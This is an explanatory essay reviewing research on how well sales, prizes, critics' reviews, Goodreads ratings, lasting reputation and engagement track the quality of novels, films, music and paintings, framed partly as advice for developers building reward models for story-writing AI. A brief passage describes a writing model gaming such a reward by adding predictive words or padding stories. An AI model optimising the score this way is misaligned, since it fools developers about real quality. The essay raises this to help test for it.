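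The more successful adventure stories used more connecting words, such as "which" and "though", and more verbs of thinking, such as "remembered". The less successful ones used more action verbs, extreme words such as "breathless", and words for body parts. Across genres, popular books used more nouns and prepositions and fewer verbs and adverbs, and they were no easier to read than less popular ones.

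Downloads from a library of old books are a better measure of whether a book is still read than of how well it sold. People may download a novel because a teacher assigned it, so the program may partly be detecting the kind of prose that schools and universities prefer. It could also be detecting a book's age, if the famous books in a genre tend to come from a different period than the forgotten ones.

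For *The Bestseller Code* (2016), the former publisher Jodie Archer and the literary scholar Matthew Jockers trained programs on the themes, plots, style and characters of recent novels. They reported that the programs could tell *New York Times* bestsellers from other novels about 80% of the time. They also found that characters in bestsellers "need" and "want" things more often, although in the Gutenberg adventure stories "want" was associated with the less successful books.

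This contrast suggests that there is no single style of success, and a direct comparison supports that. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) compared bestsellers, winners of the Nobel and other prizes, and canonical novels identified from sources such as the Penguin Classics series and university reading lists. Canonical and highbrow books had a different textual profile from bestsellers. A program could distinguish the kinds of successful book from ordinary novels with an F-measure of up to 77%, but it usually had more trouble distinguishing them from each other, so they also share features. A developer who trained one reward model on sales and another on prizes would therefore probably get models that agreed about some stories but not others.

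### Publishers, authors and blurbs

Publishers can forecast sales using information that isn't in the text. In *Success in books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) did this for 9,702 hardcovers published in the United States in 2015. Their program used each author's previous sales and number of visits to their Wikipedia page, as well as the book's genre, topic, month of publication and publisher. It compared a new book with each book in its training data, predicted which would sell more, and used these predictions to rank the new book by sales.

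The publisher was a strong predictor of sales in every genre. An author's previous sales were very important for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's fame mattered more for literary fiction and religious books. Wang and colleagues used the publisher partly as a proxy for marketing, which is hard to measure directly. But publishers also select manuscripts, and the researchers suggest that prestigious publishers attract better authors and books. The publisher could therefore predict sales because of advertising, quality or both.

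The study can't show that the writing matters less than the author's name, because the program didn't use the text of the books. Its only data on a book's contents were genre codes and the publisher's one-paragraph description. Two spy novels with similar blurbs would have had much the same data, even if one was far better written.

Language models can process entire novels, but their training data may include reviews, bestseller lists and discussions of a published novel, so their predictions may reflect how the book actually did instead of the quality of the text. Removing the title and the author's name might not help if the model can still identify the book from its characters. A fair test would use books published after the model's training data ended and record the forecasts before any sales figures came in.

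### Why an accurate test finds few bestsellers

An accuracy of 80% is less useful to a publisher than it sounds, because most tests use equal numbers of hits and flops, while real bestsellers are rare. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 50 (0.5%) would become bestsellers. A model that is right 80% of the time about each group flags 40 of the 50 bestsellers. It also flags 20% of the other 9,950, which is 1,990 manuscripts. Only 40 of the 2,030 flagged manuscripts, or about 2%, become bestsellers.

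The test still helps, because a flagged manuscript is four times as likely as a random one to be a bestseller. But the publisher has to read about 50 flagged manuscripts to find each bestseller, and rejects ten bestsellers without reading them. Half of the flagged manuscripts would be bestsellers only if the test correctly rejected 99.6% of the non-bestsellers while still finding 40 bestsellers.

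The same calculation applies to the songs in Interiano's study. If the program was equally accurate about hits and flops and was run on all the 2014 songs in the data, only about 10% of the songs it flagged from their sound would have charted. With the artist's fame included, about 19% would have. A program that predicted that every song would fail would have been right 96% of the time but would have found no hits.

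The odds are worse across the whole book market. Wang's team report that more than three million books came out in the United States in 2015 and about 500 became *New York Times* bestsellers. The 80% test would flag 400 of those bestsellers along with roughly 600,000 other books.

Low base rates matter less to a developer who compares stories in pairs, if each pair contains one bestseller and one other book. The 80% test then flags only the bestseller in 64% of pairs and only the other book in 4%, assuming its errors on the two are independent. If the developer tosses a coin for the remaining 32%, they pick the bestseller 80% of the time overall. But only about 1% of random pairs from the publisher's 10,000 manuscripts contain exactly one bestseller. In almost all the rest, neither book is a bestseller, and the test's accuracy doesn't show whether it can pick the better one.

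### From predicting demand to rewarding a writer

A program that passed all these tests and could forecast the sales of new novels from their text would be a model of demand, because it would estimate how many people would buy a book. Accurate forecasts would be strong evidence that the text influences sales or is closely associated with something else that does. Using the program as a reward would require further assumptions.

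A program can predict sales well from features that have no effect of their own, so changing a feature may not change sales. If well-read authors use "which" more often and also write better plots, the word will help to predict success, but adding it to a dull story won't improve the plot. A writing model trained on the program's score might add the word anyway, just as it might pad its stories if a reward model scored longer ones higher. Interiano and colleagues similarly warn against predicting that a particular song will succeed just because it is happy, party-like and sung by a woman.

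Another assumption is that a feature would still help once many people used it. In *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, Askin and Mauskapf (2017) studied nearly 27,000 songs from the American Hot 100 and found that a song's chart position depended partly on how similar it was to its peers. In an earlier version of this research, songs too similar to their neighbours had a harder time climbing the chart. If thousands of composers followed the same program's advice, their songs would become more alike, and the advice could stop working. This concern is now practical because researchers have begun to build popularity predictors for AI-generated music, such as *APEX* (2026).

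Even if both assumptions held, the writing model would only learn to produce books that sell. Whether those books were also better would depend on why people bought them, which a sales forecast doesn't show. A developer could test for improvement by training a writing model on the program's scores and asking readers to compare its stories from before and after training, without telling them which were which. If the scores rose but readers didn't prefer the later stories, the model would have learned only how to score well.

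## How sales compare with critics, prizes and reader ratings

Researchers have compared sales, reviews, prizes and audience ratings for the same works to see how well they agree. Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, cite more than twenty studies, mostly of films, in which critics' opinions had a significant but weak relation to popularity or sales, with correlations usually below 0.35. The correlations depend a lot on which works, experts and commercial measures the researchers choose.

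### Films

Holbrook and Addis studied 219 films from 2000 and 192 from 2003. They took critics' opinions from the review website Rotten Tomatoes and ordinary viewers' opinions from IMDb, where anyone can rate a film from 1 to 10. They measured popular appeal by the number of people who rated a film on IMDb in a later period, assuming that a film gains raters when people recommend it. Their index of market success combined the number of screens a film opened on, its American ticket sales and its video rentals.

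| Correlation between | Films from 2000 | Films from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores and viewers' ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Critics' scores and number of later votes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Critics' scores and market success | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Viewers' ratings and market success | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Number of later votes and market success | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Critics and IMDb users largely agreed about which films were good, but the films they preferred did slightly worse commercially. If ratings and market success all followed bell curves, critics and IMDb users would rank about 87% of pairs of films from 2000 in the same order. Rankings by critics' scores and by market success would match for only about 41% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

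Critics' ratings can also correlate positively with commercial success. In *The Influence of Expert Reviews on Consumer Demand for Experience Goods*, Reinstein and Snyder (2005) studied 609 films and found that ratings in Leonard Maltin's film guide correlated at 0.25 with opening-weekend revenue and 0.35 with total revenue. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 for the television critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, who gave each film a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These results likely differ from Holbrook and Addis's partly because Reinstein and Snyder left out 137 films that had opened on fewer than 50 screens. An acclaimed drama that opens in ten cinemas can't earn much, so including such films lowers the correlation. Holbrook and Addis also counted the number of opening screens as part of success, although distributors choose that number before the public has seen the film.

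Distribution matters far more than reviews for a film's first weekend. In Reinstein and Snyder's main analysis, an extra thousand screens went with about 3.4 times the opening revenue, while an extra point on Maltin's four-point scale went with about 31% more. Distributors presumably book more screens for films they expect to be popular, so the screens themselves don't explain all of that difference. The higher correlation with total revenue is what we would expect if advertising fills cinemas in the first weekend and viewers' recommendations matter more later.

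Holbrook and Addis argue that marketing hides the public's good taste. They used a partial correlation, which estimates how two things are related among films with equal market success. If C is critics' scores, V is the number of later votes and M is market success, the formula is

(r_CV − r_CM × r_VM) / √((1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_VM²))

For the films from 2000, this raises the correlation between critics' scores and later votes from 0.25 to 0.56. The result for 2003 is almost the same.

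Adjusting for market success isn't fair, because ticket sales depend on whether people like a film as well as on how hard the studio promoted it. Suppose an action film and a quiet drama each earned $20 million. The drama probably opened on fewer screens, so audiences must have liked it unusually well for it to earn as much. Comparing films with equal takings therefore makes critics' favourites look more popular than they generally are. A developer who labels films by their takings also gets the unadjusted figures, in which critics' favourites did slightly worse.

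### Recordings of one song

Popular and expert opinion can differ for reasons other than marketing. Holbrook and Addis describe a 2006 study by Holbrook, Kathleen Lacher and Michael LaTour, who used 200 recordings of the jazz standard "My Funny Valentine" by different artists. Professionally trained musicians judged how excellent each performance was, and college students rated how much they enjoyed it. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.37. Distribution and price could not affect this result because the students were given the recordings to hear.

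A separate group of students judged the excellence of the recordings rather than how much they enjoyed them. Their judgments correlated with the musicians' at 0.55. People with no training can apparently recognise some of what experts admire without enjoying it as much. This may partly explain why IMDb users agreed so well with film critics, since the IMDb scale runs from "awful" to "excellent". The study did not include sales, and all the recordings were of one song, so it can't show whether hit songs are better than flops.

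### Novels

Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Literary Quality*, compared 14 measures of success for about 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The measures included bestseller lists, literary prizes, college syllabi, anthologies and ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers give books up to five stars.

| Novels | Number | Average Goodreads rating | Average number of ratings |
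|---|---|---|---|
| All novels | about 9,000 | 3.75 | 14,000 |
| Bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 | 120,000 |
| Pulitzer Prize winners and finalists | 53 | 3.91 | 135,000 |
| National Book Award winners and finalists | 108 | 3.83 | 62,000 |
| By authors often assigned in college courses | 477 | 3.78 | 110,000 |
| By authors in the Norton anthologies | 401 | 3.74 | 74,000 |
| By winners and finalists of romance awards | 54 | 4.09 | 32,000 |

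Goodreads users rated the bestsellers about a fifth of a star higher than the average novel. That is about half a standard deviation, which *A Matter of Perspective* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024), a description of the dataset, gives as 0.36 stars. Prizewinners and finalists also did well. Novels by authors who appear on syllabi and in anthologies were rated close to the average, despite having many more readers.

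Feldkamp and colleagues found that the measures fell roughly into two groups. One contained Goodreads ratings, the number of people who had rated a book and the number of libraries that held it. The other contained syllabi, the Norton anthologies, the Penguin Classics series and the Nobel Prize. Bestseller status correlated with measures in both groups, most strongly with the syllabi. They conclude that audiences are less polarised than Bourdieu suggested.

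The two groups don't simply correspond to experts and the public. Goodreads users' lists of classics and of the best books of the twentieth century both overlap with the syllabi and anthologies. Yet Goodreads users rated novels by anthologised authors no better than average. Some people may vote for a novel as a classic because they know its reputation, while others may sincerely think it is great even though they didn't enjoy it.

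The correlation between two lists can also look low just because one is much longer than the other. The dataset has 139 bestsellers and 477 novels by authors on syllabi. Even if every bestseller were by one of those authors, the correlation would be only about 0.53. The syllabus list is also imprecise because it includes all of an author's novels in the dataset, even if colleges assign only one.

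The choice of novels also matters. Bizzoni and colleagues explain that the compilers of the original collection favoured books that many libraries held. Libraries buy some novels because borrowers ask for them and others because courses require them. As in a ranked feed, this selection probably makes popularity and prestige look less closely related than they are among all published novels. Comparisons of sales and reviews also exclude most manuscripts, because publishers rejected them.

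### Averages from people who disagree

Individual experts and readers agree with one another much less than averages of their ratings do. In Reinstein and Snyder's data, Siskel's and Ebert's verdicts correlated at only 0.35. Holbrook and Addis's average scores, which combined about 80 reviewers per film, correlated at 0.89 with an index based on six other critics' books of reviews. A study that uses one famous critic can therefore find a much weaker relation between reviews and sales than a study that averages dozens, even if all the critics are equally perceptive.

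Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, measured how much readers disagree. They analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings that 67,012 people gave to 49,674 books. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30%. They had expected books to account for 5% to 9%, based on earlier research into written jokes.

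The 30% comes from some readers habitually giving higher ratings than others, which doesn't mean they disagree about which books are better. If Ann gives three novels 5, 4 and 3 stars and Ben gives them 4, 3 and 2, they rank the novels identically. Disagreement about particular books is part of the other 66%, along with mood, carelessness and ratings from people who never read the book. When the differences in generosity are removed, the book still accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation.

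Rosenbusch and Korthals checked whether more committed readers agreed with each other more. Among 5,464 people who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the book's share rose to 7.7% and the reader's fell to 18%. The book's share changed less, to 3.9%, when they included only readers who had liked other books in the same genre. When they used software to classify written reviews as positive or negative, the book's share was 4.1%.

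The 2025 paper concludes that the contents of professionally published books don't predict how much a random reader will enjoy them. In the journal version, *Are Some Books Better Than Others?* (2026), Rosenbusch and Korthals write instead that the average response to a book doesn't predict a random reader's enjoyment. The second wording is more accurate, because the book's share measures only agreement among readers. If half of readers loved a novel's long sentences and half hated them, the contents would matter a lot, but the novel's average rating might be the same as that of one that left everyone indifferent.

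An average of many ratings can still rank books well. If the book accounts for a share *s* of the variation, and *n* randomly chosen readers rate each book, the correlation between their average and the average of all possible readers is

√(ns / (1 + (n − 1)s))

The last column of this table adds the assumption that the scores follow bell curves.

| Ratings per book | Correlation with the average of all readers | Pairs of books in the right order |
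|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 95% |

Averaging ratings from a large group of readers mostly cancels out their personal reactions and leaves the small part they share. About 44 practised reviewers would give as reliable an average as 100 ordinary readers. But even a perfect average has a correlation of only 0.19 with another individual reader's rating. Rosenbusch and Korthals advise readers to ignore general ratings when choosing a book, and they are largely right. A developer can still learn a lot from ratings about which of two stories a thousand readers would prefer on average.

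### Who chooses to read and rate

These calculations assume that every book gets a random sample of readers, but people choose books that they expect to like. In a long fantasy series, for example, readers who disliked the first volume rarely buy the fifth, so the fifth may have a higher average rating even if it is worse. More ratings from the same sort of people won't correct this bias.

Romance authors average 4.09 on Goodreads and anthologised authors average 3.74, but part of this gap may come from differences in who reads them and why. Someone who buys a prizewinning romance probably enjoys romances, whereas many people read James Joyce or William Faulkner because a teacher told them to. The gap therefore doesn't show that a typical reader would prefer the romances.

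In *The Paradox of Publicity* (2014), Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared about 39,000 Goodreads reviews of 64 books that had either won a major literary prize or been shortlisted and lost. After the announcement, the winners attracted more readers, but their ratings fell further than those of the losing finalists. The text of the winning books hadn't changed, so the drop in ratings must have come from their readers.

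Suppose 1,000 people who like experimental fiction give a novel an average of 4.5 stars. It wins a prize, and 3,000 people who rarely read such books try it and give it an average of 3.7. The overall average falls to 3.9, even though no one changed their mind and many of the new readers liked the book. A losing finalist that its original audience rated 4.4 now seems much better. Kovács and Sharkey suggest that some readers also react against a book because it has become popular, which would lower its ratings further.

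Prizewinners' ratings can fall in this way and still be above average, as they were in Feldkamp and colleagues' data, if they started high enough. But the effect makes ratings and sales harder to compare. Success attracts readers who are less suited to a book, so a bestseller with 3.9 stars may please a typical reader more than a cult novel with 4.3. Comparing two books using only the ratings of people who rated both can reduce this problem. It also removes differences in how generously the two audiences rate, but those people may not be typical of either audience.

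### Whether critics influence sales or predict them

A well-reviewed film may sell more tickets because people trust the reviews, or because critics and audiences like the same films. In *Film Critics: Influencers or Predictors?*, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Steven Shugan (1997) called the first explanation the influence effect and the second the prediction effect. They compared the percentage of positive reviews for 56 long-running films from the early 1990s with ticket sales in each of the first eight weeks, according to Reinstein and Snyder.

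Eliashberg and Shugan assumed that any influence reviews had on ticket sales would fade over the weeks. They found that reviews were only weakly related to sales in the first four weeks and more strongly related in the next four, so they concluded that critics mostly predict a film's success rather than influence it. Their sample was limited to long-running films, so it left out any that bad reviews helped to close early. Suman Basuroy and colleagues later applied the same method to 200 films and found that negative reviews hurt sales more in the early weeks, which suggests that critics have some influence.

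Reinstein and Snyder found a better test in the schedule of Siskel and Ebert's television programme. It usually went out on Saturday morning, and the critics reviewed 81% of the 609 films during their opening weekend. They reviewed the rest later, when it was too late to affect that weekend's ticket sales. Any relation between a late review and opening revenue must therefore be prediction. A review that came in time could both predict and influence. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

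log(opening revenue) = a + gC + bDC

where C is 1 if the critics liked the film and 0 if they didn't, and D is 1 if the review came in time and 0 if it came late. The prediction effect is *g* and the influence effect is *b*. The full version also allowed for the number of screens, genre, studio, season and Maltin's rating.

Two thumbs up went with about 4% more opening revenue than two thumbs down among films with late reviews, and about 29% more among films with timely reviews. The 25-percentage-point difference is the estimated influence of the reviews, although it is only marginally significant. Reinstein and Snyder also found that a good review raised a film's total revenue, so it didn't just persuade people to go earlier. The extra money seemed to come from other films showing that weekend, but this estimate was imprecise.

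Two thumbs up from critics raised opening revenue by about 65% for dramas and 37% for films that opened on fewer screens, but had no detectable effect on action films, comedies or wide releases. Wide releases with good reviews earned about 35% more even when the reviews came too late to affect revenue, so the critics shared the audience's taste without detectably changing what people watched.

The figure for dramas has a margin of error of about 67 percentage points either way. There were only 198 dramas, and if a fifth of them had late reviews, the comparison depends on about 40 late-reviewed films. The method also requires the timing of reviews to be unrelated to quality. Ebert told the researchers that reviews usually ran late because the previous programme had no room, and late reviews were more common on busy weekends. But films that Maltin rated highly tended to get earlier reviews,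 so the timing was not completely random.

If the result for dramas is roughly right, their ticket sales partly reflect Siskel and Ebert's opinions. A correlation between reviews and sales would then overstate how far critics and the public independently agreed. The overstatement would be smaller for action films, whose audiences seem to have ignored the two critics.

### Bestseller lists and bad reviews

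Publicity has similar effects on books. It is hard to tell whether a bestseller list increases sales, because books get onto it by selling well. In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, Alan Sorensen (2007) studied weekly sales of hardcover novels. The *New York Times* list appeared some time after the sales it was based on, and it occasionally omitted a book that had sold enough copies to qualify, so Sorensen could compare listed books with equally successful books that were missing from the list.

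Appearing on the bestseller list raised sales modestly for the average book and much more for books by first-time authors. Regular buyers of a famous novelist's books would probably have heard about the new one anyway. The difference fits the evidence from Music Lab that popularity mainly affects what people try. It also suggests that a debut novelist who just makes the list may sell many more copies than one who just misses it, even if their books are equally good.

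A bad review can also help an unknown author. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Jonah Berger, Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen, 2010) compared *New York Times* reviews with book sales and found that negative reviews reduced sales by about 15% for well-known authors but increased them by about 45% for relatively unknown ones. The researchers argue that people learn from a review that a book exists, as well as whether it is any good. Readers already knew about the well-known authors' books, so they learned only that the critic disliked them. The experiments suggest that a delay between the review and the purchase also matters, because people may remember an unfamiliar title after forgetting the critic's opinion.

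## Whether lasting reputation is better evidence of quality

Advertising and passing fashion affect a work's early sales and reviews but fade with time, so many critics trust lasting reputation more than early success. Others reply that schools, publishers and museums keep some works famous mainly because they are famous already.

### Hume's argument

The best-known case for lasting reputation comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume started with the puzzle of why people dismiss the claim that John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, was as great a writer as Milton. Beauty is a feeling in the person who reads or looks, so it might seem that nobody's taste can be wrong.

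Hume argued that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities to please almost everyone, but only in good conditions. A distracted, envious or prejudiced reader may miss these qualities, so any single reaction is unreliable. Readers in many places and periods, however, are unlikely to share the same prejudice. Homer pleased people in ancient Athens and Rome, and readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later, despite changes in religion, government and language. A bad poet may become fashionable for a while because powerful people praise him, but foreigners and later generations have no reason to repeat that praise.

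This argument is strong if each generation judges for itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 novels are good, and each generation keeps 80% of the good novels it inherits and 40% of the others. After one generation, 80 good novels and 360 others are left, so 18% of the survivors are good. After five generations, 33 good novels and 9 others are left, or 78% good. But if later generations reprint whatever the first one kept, the share of good novels stays at 18%.

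Even when every generation judges for itself, two-thirds of the good novels are forgotten. About 7% of the forgotten novels are good, compared with 10% of all the novels at the start, so being forgotten is weak evidence about a novel's quality.

Hume's own examples show some of the difficulties. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison. Today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is a classic, and few people outside universities read Addison. Bunyan's book was already hugely popular among ordinary readers, who predicted its lasting reputation better than Hume did. Hume also claimed that the Roman playwright Terence had an "undisputed empire" over people's minds. A few pages later, he admitted that French and English audiences didn't enjoy one of Terence's comedies, because the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage. Terence's reputation had outlasted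 some of the pleasure his plays gave, perhaps because schoolboys still learned Latin from them.

### Why famous works stay famous

The American literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith developed this objection in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). She accepted that a work survives at first only if it does something for somebody. After that, critics quote it, teachers assign it and publishers reprint it, so later readers are more likely to come across it than its rivals. Those readers also judge other works by standards that it helped to set. Teachers tend to excuse or explain away things in a respected old poem that would put readers off in an unknown one. The verdicts of successive generations are therefore far from independent.

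Hume thought that many people perceive beauty only dimly until someone points it out to them, and that every convert to a great poet makes further converts. He assumed that in the long run this happens only for poets who deserve it. But in the Music Lab experiments, recommendations also spread for middling songs, and converts to a lesser poet could make further converts in the same way.

A famous name can also sustain admiration for decades. *Quantifying reputation and success in art* (Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, once Berlin's most famous artwork. In the 1980s, evidence emerged that Rembrandt hadn't painted it, and it lost much of its artistic and economic value although the picture hadn't changed. People had been looking at the painting all along, but the correction came from new evidence about the painter. This weakens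 the reply a defender of Hume could make, that time corrected a prejudice.

In *The Slaughterhouse of Literature* (2000), the Italian scholar Franco Moretti estimated that even a fairly generous canon of nineteenth-century British novels contains only about 0.5% of those published. To find out why Arthur Conan Doyle is still read, he compared the Sherlock Holmes stories with detective stories by forgotten contemporaries. Many of the forgotten stories had no clues, or had clues that were no use in solving the mystery. Moretti concluded that readers chose Doyle for his clues, and that academics accepted him much later. If he is right, Doyle's reputation lasted because of the stories themselves, but they needed to be better in only one respect that readers cared about. Moretti also already knew that Doyle had lasted when he decided which features to compare.

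Bizzoni, Feldkamp and Nielbo (2024), in *Global Coherence, Local Uncertainty*, similarly object that purely social explanations ignore how far readers in different times and places agree about the canon. They used software to score the emotional tone of every sentence in 9,089 novels. Novels had slightly higher Goodreads ratings if their tone was hard to predict from one sentence to the next (a correlation of 0.15) or followed persistent long-term trends (0.19). The less predictable novels also tended to have more translations and to be in more libraries. These correlations correspond to only about 2% and 4% of the variation in ratings. Herrnstein Smith's explanation could still account for much of the rest, but so could other aspects of quality, since emotional tone is only a small part of what makes a novel good.

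### Prizewinners decades later

The economist Victor Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, compared the early success of films from 1950 to 1980 with their later reputation. He measured early success by awards and the rental fees that cinemas paid, and later reputation by three lists of the 100 best films, compiled in the late 1990s. Together, the lists included 77 films from his period.

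Measured against the biggest earner of their year, films on all three lists had originally earned about 80% more than unlisted films in his sample. Lasting reputation was therefore associated with early commercial success to some extent. The association may be stronger among films in general, because the sample included films with no award nomination and no place on a list only if they were among their year's five top earners.

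Ginsburgh concludes that awards are poor predictors of quality. Of 31 winners of the Oscar for best picture, 20 are on at least one list and only eight are on all three. In 18 of the 31 years, the winner wasn't the film that later did best on the lists. *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which won for 1952, is on none of them, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three, wasn't nominated for best picture. The Golden Globes did worse, with 45 of their 65 winners on no list.

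This seems too harsh on the Oscars. Studios released many thousands of films in those years, so a randomly chosen film had very little chance of making a list, whereas an Oscar winner had a 65% chance. The voters were evidently good at recognising strong films but much worse at picking the best one. Some of the agreement may also come from the award itself, if it led television channels and video shops to keep the winners in circulation.

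Ginsburgh also studied the Booker Prize from 1969 to 1982, measuring survival by the number of editions of each book published 11 to 20 years after the prize. Only three of the 14 winners did better than their shortlisted rivals, while nine did worse and two tied. Each shortlist had about five books, so picking winners at random would also have been right about three times. However, the sample is small, and Ginsburgh could count only editions on sale at Amazon in 2002. The comparison also can't show whether the judges had chosen a good shortlist.

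### Early luck in long careers

At the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, pianists who played early tended to finish lower, probably because the judges were still getting used to a concerto composed for the occasion. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, used this to separate the effects of high rank and talent on pianists' careers. Because the order of play is random, any career advantage for pianists who played later must come from their higher rank.

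The data cover 132 finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. The economists first predicted each pianist's rank from sex and the order in which the finalists played, then compared the predicted rank with later success. Ginsburgh reports that each higher place added about 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, to a pianist's combined rating from twelve music critics, on a scale from 0 to 48. A pianist whom luck moved up five places would therefore gain about 12 points. Highly ranked pianists also appeared in more record catalogues.

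This is the best evidence that early luck can influence a reputation among experts for years, but it has two weaknesses. A pianist's sex may affect their career in other ways, such as through discrimination, so it isolates the effect of rank less well than the order of play does. A high rank also brings invitations to perform, and that experience may make a pianist better. The critics' later ratings could then be accurate even though the pianist's original advantage was luck.

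Asmat, Borowiecki and Law studied classical music competitions in which a jury and the audience each award a prize. Winning the audience prize predicted success in later competitions, but coming first with the jury did not. The practised critics Hume favoured are therefore not always better than audiences at predicting later success.

Fraiberger and colleagues looked for similar persistence in the careers of almost 500,000 artists who exhibited between 1980 and 2016. They treated a gallery or museum as prestigious if it shared artists with other prestigious institutions. They compared artists whose first five exhibitions were, on average, at institutions in the top 20% for prestige with those who started in the bottom 40%.

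| Later outcome | Prestigious start | Low-prestige start |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years after the fifth exhibition | 39% | 14% |
| Latest exhibitions in the top 20% for prestige | 59% | 10% |
| Average highest price in galleries | $193,064 | $40,476 |

The second row covers only artists with at least ten exhibitions. Of those with a prestigious start, just 0.2% ended up in the bottom 40%. When the researchers simulated careers in which only an artist's current gallery influenced the next one, everyone drifted towards institutions of middling prestige. The simulation matched real careers only when it included about the last twelve of an artist's exhibitions.

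ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) points out that this doesn't explain why some artists started at the top. Gallery owners may have recognised their talent, or the artists may have had the right friends, and data on more careers of the same kind wouldn't show which. Fraiberger and colleagues found that artists from some countries started at much less prestigious institutions than artists from others. If talent is equally common in every country, as they assume, this suggests that access was unequal, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between two artists from the same city is luck.

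### Exposure to good and bad paintings

A work's fame may also change people's taste, because people often come to like things they have seen before. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, asked whether this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. Caillebotte was a rich painter who bought his friends' work when few other people wanted it. When he died in 1894, he left his collection to the French state, which took about half of it after years of argument. Many of these are now among the best-known Impressionist paintings.

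Cutting matched 66 pictures from the collection with 66 similar ones by the same painters. He and an assistant then counted how often each appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries, and found 4,232 appearances. Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared more often, whether or not they recognised it. Children showed no such tendency. Adults may have grown fond of pictures they had seen many times without remembering them, or the more common pictures may be better in ways that, as Hume would say, take practice to notice.

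To separate these explanations, Cutting showed paintings to students during a lecture course, for two seconds at a time, according to (Roughly) Daily. He showed the lesser-known paintings four times as often as the famous ones, and the students came to like them more. For example, 57% to 77% of adults in Cutting's earlier studies preferred the better-known of Caillebotte's two paintings of workmen scraping a floor, but only 41% of these students did. Other famous pictures kept their advantage, and 75% of the students still preferred the better-known of two Cézanne views of L'Estaque.

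All of these paintings were good, so familiarity might have helped students notice their merits. For *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues therefore used paintings by the American Thomas Kinkade, whose sentimental landscapes many critics despise, and the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. They showed students slides of some pictures more often than others (Big Think). After repeated showings, students liked the Kinkades less and the Millais paintings more, according to the University of Leeds, where two of the researchers worked.

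Together, the experiments suggest that exposure can decide which of several good paintings becomes a favourite but can't make a bad painting a favourite. That would fit Music Lab, where the worst songs never did extremely well. Cutting likewise assumes that the paintings in the canon deserve their place, but that many others deserve a place just as much.

However, the evidence is thin. Cutting's pictures came from eight painters in one movement, and Meskin's team used only one bad painter and one good one. The students might have tired of Kinkade's glowing colours rather than noticed that he was a bad painter. A bigger problem is how Meskin's team chose the pictures. They considered another supposedly bad painter, Armen Eloyan, but dropped him because his paintings grew on them. They reasoned that they would have come to like the paintings less if the paintings were really bad. Researchers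 who exclude any bad art that grows on people are unlikely to find that exposure makes people like bad art.

### How works are forgotten

In *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (2019), Cristian Candia and colleagues studied how attention to songs, films, biographies and other works fades on average. Their model has two stores of attention. People talk about a new work, and this talk fades quickly, but some of it passes into lasting records such as books and archives, which lose attention slowly. If *p* is the rate at which talk dies out, *r* the rate at which it passes into records and *q* the rate at which records fade, the attention left after *t* years is proportional to

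(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)

The first term accounts for a steep early fall and the second for a long tail. The researchers estimated that the early phase lasts about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies. So a song's streams two years after release still largely reflect the initial talk. But the curve describes averages and doesn't explain why people remember one hit and forget another.

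Bestsellers vary widely in how well they last. The top American fiction bestseller of 1925 was *Soundings* by A. Hamilton Gibbs, which hardly anyone reads now. F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* came out the same year and sold modestly. During the Second World War, a scheme to supply American troops with books distributed about 150,000 copies of *Gatsby*, and schools later began to teach it. Readers may have loved it once they could read it, but most forgotten novels never got a second chance on that scale. The older bestsellers in Feldkamp's data still have far more readers on Goodreads than the average novel, so *Soundings* isn't typical of bestsellers.

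Copyright law also affects which bestsellers remain available, so availability is an unreliable measure of their quality. The American law professor Paul Heald compared bestselling novels from 1913 to 1922, which were out of copyright in the United States, with those from 1923 to 1932, which were mostly still protected. In 2006, almost all of the older group were in print, compared with about three-quarters of the newer group.

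Some works can't be reconsidered. About 70% of American silent feature films are lost, including many that audiences and critics of the time admired.

A developer would have to wait decades to learn which of today's stories will last. The developer could instead train a reward model on pairs of older novels from the same year, one still read and one forgotten. But the pairs couldn't include books that have vanished completely, and, as with sales forecasts, a language model could pick the novel that is still read just by recognising a famous book.

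## What makes people click and share, and whether they value it

Lasting reputation takes decades to form, but a platform can log a click or a share within seconds. Psychologists and computer scientists have used news sites and social networks to study which items get clicked and shared, and whether people are glad to have seen them. If some feature of an item attracts clicks but leaves readers no happier, it biases engagement as a measure of quality.

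### Arousal and sharing

Psychologists distinguish a feeling's valence (how pleasant it is) from its arousal (how activated it leaves a person). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger makes people want to act, while sadness makes them less active. Awe, the admiration people feel for something greater than themselves, is pleasant and high in arousal.

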